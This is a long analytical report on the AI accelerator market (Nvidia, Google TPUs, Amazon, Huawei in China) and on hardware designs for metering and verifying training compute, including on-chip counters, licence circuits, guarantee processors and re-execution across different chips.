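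These prices help test whether buyers stay with the leading design when a rival offers more computing for the same money. Google and Amazon have cheaper chips of their own and use them at huge scale, but they still buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Both rent out computing, and Nvidia's chips are still the most popular among their customers.

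A cloud company places new orders every year and can divide them between designs, whereas the buyers in Arthur's model choose only once. The company can add TPUs without abandoning any of its Nvidia software.

Shortages make it harder to tell which designs buyers prefer, because customers may buy whatever is available. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, which leaves room for rivals. But Epoch cites an analyst who claims that Google had to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs.

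### The alternatives expand in 2026

Until recently, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, quotes Alphabet's chief financial officer as telling investors that the company first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. She expected most of the revenue in 2027. TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware). But in July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google still kept most of its TPUs for itself.

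The list of TPU customers has grown quickly. In late October, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that, within a single week, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing tied about $400 billion of its computing commitments to them. These are mostly plans, so they are better evidence of which chips will be used over the next few years than of which are used today.

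Google has also made TPUs easier to adopt. Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips* reports that Google released TorchTPU as open source in October, so that developers can run existing PyTorch code on TPUs without rewriting it. Code with custom CUDA kernels would still need changes. The same report says the TPU business has nearly 100 customers.

Amazon began offering Trainium3 widely in December 2025, but has not said how many it has made. GO Markets, a broker, reports that Amazon's chip businesses have passed $20 billion in annualised revenue. That figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which supports Amazon's servers, so Trainium's own revenue is unclear. Microsoft has put some of its own Maia accelerators into service, but has published little about how many. Ríos and colleagues cite a 2026 news report that Anthropic was in talks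 to use Microsoft's chips too.

Meta said in March that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips. Epoch thinks most of these were older versions, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

AMD, like Nvidia, sells its accelerators to anyone, but it depends on a few very large customers. Epoch attributes most of AMD's AI chip sales in 2024 to Meta and Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. By comparison, all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts. If OpenAI carries out the agreement in full, AMD will become a major supplier to a company that has so far relied mostly on Nvidia.

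### China's move to Huawei

In China, government decisions have affected the market more than price has. Nvidia designed the weaker A800, H800 and H20 chips to comply with American export controls, but the United States blocked the first two in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* that Nvidia then sold no H20s to China for a whole quarter, while revenue at the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon grew about 44-fold.

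The United States changed course in December 2025 and allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, but by then China's own policy had become an obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes Chinese government pressure on data centres to use domestic chips, and limits on which institutions could order the H200. In May 2026 American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled awaiting Chinese clearance, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market at 8%, far below Tom's Hardware's earlier figure, so neither should be taken as precise.

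By April 2026, Epoch had concluded that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is much weaker. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese makers will have about 13% of the global accelerator market in 2026, but this is based on the number of chips shipped and does not adjust for their computing power.

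Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on smuggled memory or foreign stock bought before the controls tightened. Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026.

Software is another difficulty. Epoch reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek has since trained its newer V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, and that it runs the finished model on Huawei's Ascend 950. But in the training documents they examined, Zhipu AI was the only notable developer to disclose using Ascend.

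Huawei could improve its software the way Nvidia did. As Chinese developers run more work on Ascend chips, they find faults and slow kernels. Huawei can fix these and use what it learns to design the next chip. Better software then attracts more developers. Epoch considers this possible, but thinks the process has barely begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind CUDA. Other Chinese chips may also divide developers' attention. Ríos and colleagues searched for seven families of Chinese hardware, including Cambricon's and Baidu's, most of which have their own software tools.

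### Four possible outcomes

The market could settle on one worldwide standard, a few widely used designs, or separate American and Chinese standards, or it could fragment among many makers. These outcomes can overlap. For example, China could have its own standard while several American designs compete elsewhere.

**One global standard.** Nvidia's architecture is the obvious candidate. Its software is the most familiar, cloud companies buy its chips because customers ask for them, and it expects $1 trillion in orders for its two newest generations across 2026 and 2027. GO Markets' optimistic case for Nvidia is continued strong demand and an ecosystem deeply embedded in AI computing, but that could bring high sales without every rival disappearing. The largest buyers have a strong financial reason to keep alternatives alive, and Nvidia cannot become the standard in China without permission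 from both the US and Chinese governments. A good sign of this outcome would be Google or Amazon giving up its own accelerators, or a second company selling chips that run compiled CUDA programs at close to full speed, as AMD's chips did with programs compiled for Intel's x86 processors.

Specialisation makes wide fragmentation more likely. Google now plans four versions of its latest TPU, and its chip chief, Amin Vahdat, told The Straits Times that "the future is going to be about specialisation". However, the two newest versions reuse existing silicon, and Google's software supports the whole family, so programmers may hardly notice the variety. AI systems that write kernels could also help small chipmakers.

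Small makers have struggled recently. Intel missed a 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators, and Nvidia absorbed much of Groq, a start-up that made inference chips. In *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, Peddie counts 108 companies that make AI processors and expects only 25 to survive until 2030. The makers that Epoch does not track probably account for less than 10% of the world's computing power. Fragmentation would look more likely if their share reached 20% or more.

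Forkast predicts a permanent split between American and Chinese standards, with China's AI industry built around Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long warned that export controls encourage Chinese rivals, although he has a commercial interest in ending the controls. The split in purchases is already well under way, but a split in standards would also require Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips first and to keep doing so when they had a choice.

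Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese companies to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The clearest test of that preference would be whether they still chose Huawei's Ascend chips if the US and Chinese governments allowed free sales of Nvidia's. If another Chinese chipmaker adopted Huawei's software platform, that would be a sign that China was forming one standard rather than several.

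**A few large designs** are the most likely outcome outside China. Developing an accelerator and its software costs too much for most companies, but Nvidia's profit margin makes it worthwhile for the largest. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by The Straits Times, expects sales of Google's TPUs to grow from about $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, not counting TPUs rented through its cloud. The 2028 figure would be about a quarter of the $500 billion a year that Nvidia expects on average from its orders for 2026 and 2027. Google would then be a large second supplier, and Nvidia would probably still lead.

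Forecasts like this depend on Google finding enough manufacturing capacity and on AI spending staying high. A better sign that the market isn't settling on one design would be two designs besides Nvidia's each supplying more than 10% of new computing power for several years, including a period when customers could get as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. If sales of TPUs and Trainium fell as soon as Nvidia's shortage ended, that would suggest many buyers had chosen them only because they couldn't get enough Nvidia chips.

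## How could a chip meter its own training compute?

If several chip designs stay in use, a verifier will have to measure training on accelerators from different makers. The European Commission's hardware-based formula works for all of them. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate, the share of that peak the run achieved and the run's length in seconds. But most of these figures come from the company whose claim is in doubt. A chip could supply some of them if it had a meter that its owner could not falsify.

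### A 30-day training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and the run achieves 40% of it:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has just crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 39% utilisation, it would have stayed just below.

An inspector can count chips and look up their peak rate on a data sheet. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on how well the software runs, and even the operator can get it wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by Nvidia engineers, describes a review of large internal clusters where training averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, well below the 35–50% that the engineers consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a utilisation figure.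 One job on 288 GPUs reported 54%, but counters inside the chips showed 26%, because the training software used a formula that did not fit part of the model. In the 10,000-chip example, those two figures would give 1.39 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an honest mistake could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Counting in different number formats

Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak rate, so the same 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation would perform 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, or reach the original total in 15 days. A run can also mix the two formats, and if the chips split their working time evenly between them, the 30-day total would be 1.54 × 10²⁵. A verifier therefore needs to know how long the chips worked in each format.

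American export controls get around this by giving more weight to longer numbers. Their measure of a chip, Total Processing Performance (TPP), is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

where a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in one format and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in the other, so the choice of format hardly matters. This lets officials compare chips that favour different formats. Amazon's Trainium2, with 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, comes to about 10,400. Under the rules of October 2023, a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a data-centre chip under control.

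A regulator could weight the operations in a training run by their bit length, as TPP does when rating chips. The 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the 30-day run would then both come to about 1.64 × 10²⁶, whereas the EU's method counts the 8-bit version as twice as large.

If a company instead trains the same model on the same data once in each format, the formula 6 × P × D gives the same number of operations both times, so the EU treats the two runs alike. The weighted total for the 8-bit run is half as large, because the chips finish in half the time. A meter designed for one count would need extra information to produce the other, because the EU's count depends on the size of the model and its data, while the weighted count depends on how much the hardware is used.

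A program's code doesn't reliably show which number format the chip uses either. If a programmer requests calculations in the TF32 format, Nvidia's matrix library may run them with kernels that mainly use the 16-bit circuits.

### Operations the model did not need

Chips perform more operations than a model's arithmetic requires. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations. But kernels work in tiles, and when a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the kernel fills the gap with zeros and multiplies those too. If two matrices each have 4,100 rows and columns and the tiles are 128 wide in every direction, the chip does the work for 4,224 rows and columns, which takes about 9% more operations.

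The Nvidia team measured an average excess of 2–3% for large matrices whose sizes were multiples of 128. For other large matrices, the average was about 5% and the maximum about 12%. The Commission's formula based on parameters and tokens leaves out this padding, but a meter in the chip would count it. Subtracting 3% for padding would reduce the 30-day run from 1.03 × 10²⁵ to 9.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

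Recomputation has a larger effect. A developer who saves memory by repeating the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token, instead of the formula's six. If the legal total leaves out the repeats, the meter would read a third too high, and a reading of 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations would correspond to a legal total of 7.7 × 10²⁴.

Padding and recomputation both make the meter read high. A reading below 10²⁵ would therefore be good evidence that a run stayed under the threshold, provided the reading covered every chip involved and nobody had tampered with it. If the reading were above the threshold, the regulator would need details of the software to work out the legal total.

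### Using the counters already in the chip

Nvidia's chips already record much of what a meter would need. Ansari cites a RAND report that lists counters in the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. The Nvidia team needed only two readings to estimate utilisation. One is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. The other is the chip's clock speed, which the hardware keeps adjusting to control heat and power. The formula is

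utilisation ≈ share of busy cycles × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores work in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. The method requires no changes to the training program and no knowledge of the model. It ignores the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, but this leaves out little, because each H100 multiprocessor can perform 4,096 operations per cycle on its tensor cores and only 256 on its ordinary units. A developer who moved the matrix arithmetic to the ordinary units to avoid the counter would lose about 94% of the chip's speed.

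In controlled tests on two generations of GPU and four number formats, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true utilisation after a correction for padding. For the 30-day run, an error of two points either way gives a range of 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That error is much smaller than the 30% margin the Commission allows, but still too large to show whether a run so close to the threshold crossed it.

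Agreement was weaker in practice, with a correlation of 0.78 between the estimates and the self-reported figures of 608 real training jobs. Errors in the reports caused some of the disagreement, and the counters helped to find two of those errors.

The two readings do not show which number format the tensor cores were using. They are enough to calculate a total weighted by bit length, as in TPP, but the EU's count also requires a record of the formats. Nvidia's profiling tools can read separate counters for each format, but profiling slows the program down, and engineers use it for short tests rather than months of training.

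A bigger problem is that Nvidia built these counters for operators who want accurate figures, but a prover who wants to report false figures controls the computer that reads the counters. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest of the three main designs for an on-chip meter, but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

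*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that would take its meter readings inside a protected area and sign them, so that a verifier could confirm that they came from that chip unaltered. If someone had tampered with the meter itself, however, the chip would sign a false reading.

The meter could also count something simpler than FLOP. O'Gara and colleagues list candidates including memory traffic, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Petrie's earlier firmware design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them. A chip is likely to have several clocks, so comparing them might reveal tampering.

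A cycle count gives only an upper bound on the work a chip did. At 40% utilisation, it would overstate that work by a factor of 2.5. It could support a generous limit on each cluster's compute, but not a decision about a run of 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even a perfectly accurate count of each chip's computation would not show which model it was for. A company could claim that 80% of its computing went to running finished models when the whole data centre was training a new one.

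### Licences checked by thousands of small circuits

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block controls some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as a switch that routes data left or right, and stops doing that job when its licence runs out. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero.
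2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs, and at zero the block stops.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block needs only the authority's public key, which the maker builds into the circuit, so the chip contains no secret for a thief to extract. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because the authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that may be shielded and offline.

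Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, almost all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The number of blocks is the main defence, because an attacker who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same on every other chip. Petrie aims to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and he accepts that a skilled attacker might unlock a few.

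Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with payment terminals and smartcards suggests that a block also needs protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage, and these defences take up space. But even if each block were five times the size, 10,000 of them would use only about 2.5% of the H100's transistors.

The design is a crude meter because a block that routes data counts packets, not the multiplications that follow. Someone would have to work out how the two are related for each chip and type of program. The licences would cap how much the chip could do, and the authority would know that cap from its own records, but not how much of the allowance the owner had used or on which model.

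Licensing would also be a lot of work. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which means 20 million licences a day for the 10,000 chips in the example. He suggests that licences last for days so that a broken connection does not stop the chips.

The 2024 firmware version would be simpler, with one allowance for the whole chip, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one mechanism instead of thousands. Intel already sells a product of this kind, which lets customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor.

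### A second processor that monitors the traffic

The third design can link the chip's work to a model. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a "flexHEG", an accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor. It could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

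Adding up the totals from different chips would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a combined total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, solve this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

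1. Operators switch each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new entry at zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole list of entries.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any chips that are missing from its own list.
4. If a chip is on both lists, the guarantee processor keeps the higher figure instead of adding the two.

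In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. A full record of every operation would be far less practical, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would add about a gigabyte to it every second.

The list shows which chips could have contributed to a result. If a company claimed that half its cluster was doing unrelated work, but data had passed from that half to the model, that half's operations would be included in the model's total.

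A company could try to hide earlier training by saving a partly trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and confirm where it came from, or the guarantee processor could accept only data that had reached a minimum age. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and data had to wait three months, a company that split a 10²⁷ FLOP run into ten parts would need more than two years to finish it. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, but the guarantee processor would record them to keep the total small.

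The total would still differ from the EU's because it would include recomputation and could miss work whose results no chip passes on. For example, it could miss failed attempts to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's total includes.

The guarantee processor also cannot independently measure how many operations its accelerator performs. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can get this number from performance counters, the accelerator's instructions or the accelerator's power use. It could check some of the work by repeating randomly chosen calculations. Apart from those checks, the third design depends on the same counters as the first, though the enclosure would make them harder to tamper with.

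Encrypting the traffic would prevent anyone from altering the lists between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. For an H100 sending 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, that is equivalent to about 3% of the chip's 8-bit computing power. For the slower connection to the wider network, it would be about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption.

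The enclosure may be harder to build. It has to detect drilling and probing while letting out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each B200. Petrie and Aarne cannot say how much it would cost to open each enclosure, but they think governments could probably break into the best ones available today. Verifying past use may only require that opening many enclosures leaves visible damage. Ansari also points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator.

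### Adapting a meter to another chip

None of these designs would work on every accelerator without changes, but each has parts that engineers could reuse.

| Design | What engineers would have to redo | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | The counter for the matrix unit, the peak rate in each number format and the correction for padding | The utilisation formula, the way of signing readings and clock-cycle counting |
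| Licence blocks | The choice of operations to control, the position of the blocks and the check that no data can avoid them | The block's circuit, the licence format and the signing keys |
| Guarantee processor | The count of local operations, the connections to the chip and its network, and the enclosure with its cooling | The processor, the method of combining totals and the encryption |

The Nvidia team's counter-based formula worked on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, even though the two generations use different matrix instructions, because it measures whether the tensor cores are busy, whichever instruction started them. The same approach could work on Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's matrix units if the makers provided a suitable counter. Cerebras would need to count activity across all its small cores.

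Petrie's blocks use standard circuit components, and chipmakers routinely add circuits from outside suppliers. But every new chip would need its own audit, because if one path through the chip had no block, a programmer could rewrite the software to use only that path. Petrie also proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design to find hidden changes.

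The guarantee processor depends least on the accelerator's internal design, since it can monitor what goes in and out without knowing how the accelerator works inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into the network card, which data-centre operators can already replace. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards in Nvidia's large systems. A third-party card could go into servers with different accelerators and might not need the accelerator maker's help.

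However, GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. To cover this traffic, the guarantee processor would have to connect to NVLink, or the enclosure would have to surround the whole group of GPUs. Google's TPUs are connected in a grid, so one failed chip inside a sealed enclosure could disrupt traffic for the others.

A meter could also be built into high-bandwidth memory, since Samsung and other makers are working on versions that can do some computing. It could read the model's parameters and take snapshots of them. It would work on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips with fewer changes than a meter built into the processor, but not on Cerebras chips, which don't have this kind of memory.

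### How close are working meters?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. He puts cloud companies' billing records and on-site inspections in the top category, "currently deployable". He puts on-chip metering in the third, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements, where a government might attack its own chips.

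Ansari cites a timeline from Aarne, Fist and Withers, who proposed on-chip controls in a 2024 report for the American think tank CNAS. They expected leading chip companies to take 18 months to four years to develop a full version, which would then need another four years to become widespread enough. If a company had started when the report came out in January 2024, its controls would have become widespread enough between mid-2029 and early 2032.

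Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range using a different method. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading accelerators. Based on Epoch AI's data, they expect older chips to remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers start work. This assumes that global computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, unmetered chips will stay useful for longer.

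Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. But even if manufacturers had started when the proposal came out in April 2025, built-in hardware would not have been ready until late 2028 by the shortest estimate, so the proposal also covers parts that operators could add to existing chips.

A 2026 forum post gives one author's rougher estimates, based partly on conversations with semiconductor companies. Changing the chip itself would take more than two years, so Nvidia could not include the changes before the generation due in 2028. Adding a small controller to the circuit board might take a few months, and changing the firmware might take one or two. A manufacturer can also introduce new firmware at almost any point in production, but must settle changes to the chip and board much earlier.

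The quicker options are less secure. Accelerators with Secure Boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which keeps out most unauthorised changes. But Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, so that it accepts altered firmware. Companies worried about their reputation might not risk this, but a government with its own laboratories could.

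Some groups have built or started work on parts of a meter. In November 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Fist (2024). The demonstration did not count FLOP. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. They also report that Mithril and the company EQTY Lab are developing signed records of the software and data used in training, which an auditor could check against a developer's account.

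Network taps outside the chips may be quicker to test. According to the proposal *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), a demonstration should need only a server or rack for each side.

Nvidia's utilisation measure is the closest to a working meter, since it already runs across large GPU clusters. In one case, it revealed a 2.5-fold drop in a training job's efficiency that the operators had not noticed. But the measure has no protection against operators falsifying its readings.

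## Can a computation be checked on a different chip?

A verifier who does not trust a chip's meter can repeat part of the work. Rerunning a training step from the same starting point with the same data should give the same result, but in practice it often does so only on the same model of chip, because different chips round numbers differently. A verifier might therefore need to own every kind of accelerator that companies use, unless the chips shared a standard or there were some way to handle the rounding differences.

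### Rerunning a sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this kind of check for rules on large training runs. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep records that showed how training had produced it. Regulators would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Re-execution then works roughly as follows:

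1. During training, the prover regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other values needed to continue.
2. The prover gives the verifier a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. This commits the prover to the records without revealing the model.
3. The verifier picks steps at random, and the prover supplies the checkpoint, data and settings for each, probably at a secure site.
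4. The verifier reruns each step and compares the hash of the result with the one the prover committed to.

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The total number of records hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the number of checks. If the 30-day run on 10,000 H100s had 80,000 steps, 100 H100s could rerun 300 of them in about 11 days at the same speed per chip.

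The formula is less reassuring when one false record can cover many steps. Suppose the company reports 20,000 of its steps as a single step. Only one of the resulting 60,001 records is false, and 300 random checks have a 0.5% chance of including it. A verifier should therefore also rerun the steps in which the parameters changed most. Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme, does this, but Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that attackers can forge its records. The scheme has to accept results that are only close to the original, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

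### Why chips disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. FP16, a common 16-bit format, has 11 significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the chip rounds back to 2,048. As a result,

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

Accelerators usually keep running totals in 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller gaps between representable values. But each number in a large matrix product is the sum of thousands of products, so adding them in a different order still tends to change the last few digits.

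The matrix unit sets part of the order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how an A100's tensor core adds eight products to the running total at once. The core lines them up with the largest and cuts off any digits outside a fixed window. The window varies between chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that tests found 24-bit accumulation on Nvidia's V100, 25-bit on the A100 and 26-bit on the H100. The makers do not document this behaviour, so researchers have to work it out by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers.

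The kernel, the program that directs the matrix unit, determines how a long sum is split into pieces. Nvidia's library chooses a kernel partly by the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size, the number of texts the chip processes together. An answer can therefore change with the number of other texts in the batch. In Cankaya's tests, this effect disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens but persisted while models were generating text. Updating the CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 also changed a model's intermediate results by 1–5%.

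Splitting a model across several chips changes the order of addition again, because each chip adds up its own share before the network combines the totals. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that communication libraries such as Nvidia's NCCL choose the order for combining these totals based on the number of GPUs, the message size and the network layout.

All these causes are repeatable, so if the verifier knows the setup, the same chip gives the same answer every time. The exception is a kernel in which threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, because the order varies from run to run. Cankaya found such kernels in only a few inference programs, all of which used models stored as small integers. These kernels are more common in the backward pass of training, although developers can choose slower or more carefully written alternatives.

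### How much the results differ

Cankaya ran one model on seven Nvidia products, ten times on each. Every product repeated its own results exactly. Results from two versions of the A100 matched to the last bit, and so did those from two versions of the H100 and the H200. All other pairings gave different results, including the A100 and the A40, even though both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation.

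When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small arithmetic difference in the last digit can change which one a model picks, and everything after that token may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large model, set to pick the highest-scoring token every time, gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

Differences between chips build up during training. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same data order and random seed, and the parameters drifted further apart as training went on. The resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions. Rhyner and colleagues compared chips from two makers by training an 8-billion-parameter model in the 4-bit MXFP4 format on an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200, using each maker's standard matrix software. The training loss,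 a measure of the model's error, differed from the first step. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. The two setups also used different attention kernels, so the chips themselves probably explain only part of the difference.

A verifier who reruns single steps from saved checkpoints avoids most of the drift, since each rerun starts from the prover's numbers. But the hashes still won't match if even one bit differs, so the verifier has to either accept approximate matches or remove the differences.

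### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept the differences and measure them in their method for checking inference. The random choices in text generation come from a seed, a starting number that the prover can share. The verifier runs the prover's text through the same model with the same seed and compares each token with the one the model should have produced. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they don't, the method scores how far the prover's token was from being chosen, then averages the scores over many tokens.

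Tests of this method used A100 and H200 GPUs and three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The method needed about 300 tokens to detect that a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4-bit numbers, which would free computing power for other work. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For the largest model, a verifier with the same type of GPU and software as the prover could detect a slight change in the randomness setting in a few thousand tokens. When A100 and H200 results were mixed, simple averages of the scores could not detect that change, but a different way of combining the scores recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

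In a second version of the method, the prover saves a compressed sample of the model's intermediate results, and the verifier compares it with a rerun. When both sides used H200s, the prover had to save 0.28 bytes per token for the verifier to detect, with high accuracy, compression of the model's stored data about earlier tokens. When the prover used A100s and the verifier used H200s, the same accuracy required 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much. Even the larger amount is small, so in this case using different chips made verification less efficient but not impractical.

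More seriously, approximate checks can miss a change in batch size. Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 and measured which changes in the prover's setup stood out from the ordinary difference between the chips. Switching to a different 4-bit format produced a difference 27 times as large as the one between the chips, but the effect of changing the batch size was indistinguishable from hardware noise. A prover could therefore add undeclared texts to each batch, and a verifier using a different type of chip would not notice.

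### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues instead have the trainer help the auditor reproduce the result exactly. Both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer of the network, which removes nearly all the differences. The remaining differences arise when a value falls almost exactly between two possible rounded results.

Suppose the chips were rounding to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor's gets 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "up", and the auditor rounds up as well. The trainer records a direction only when a value is close to the halfway point, because copying the direction elsewhere can create a mismatch. If the trainer got 2.9999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor who got 3.0001 and copied "up" would end with 4.

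The method produced identical models on an Nvidia A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti when training an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records are a larger obstacle. Each 512-token training step of the language model produced about 20 megabytes of records after compression, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices. At four million tokens per step, the same small model would need about 160 gigabytes of records per step.

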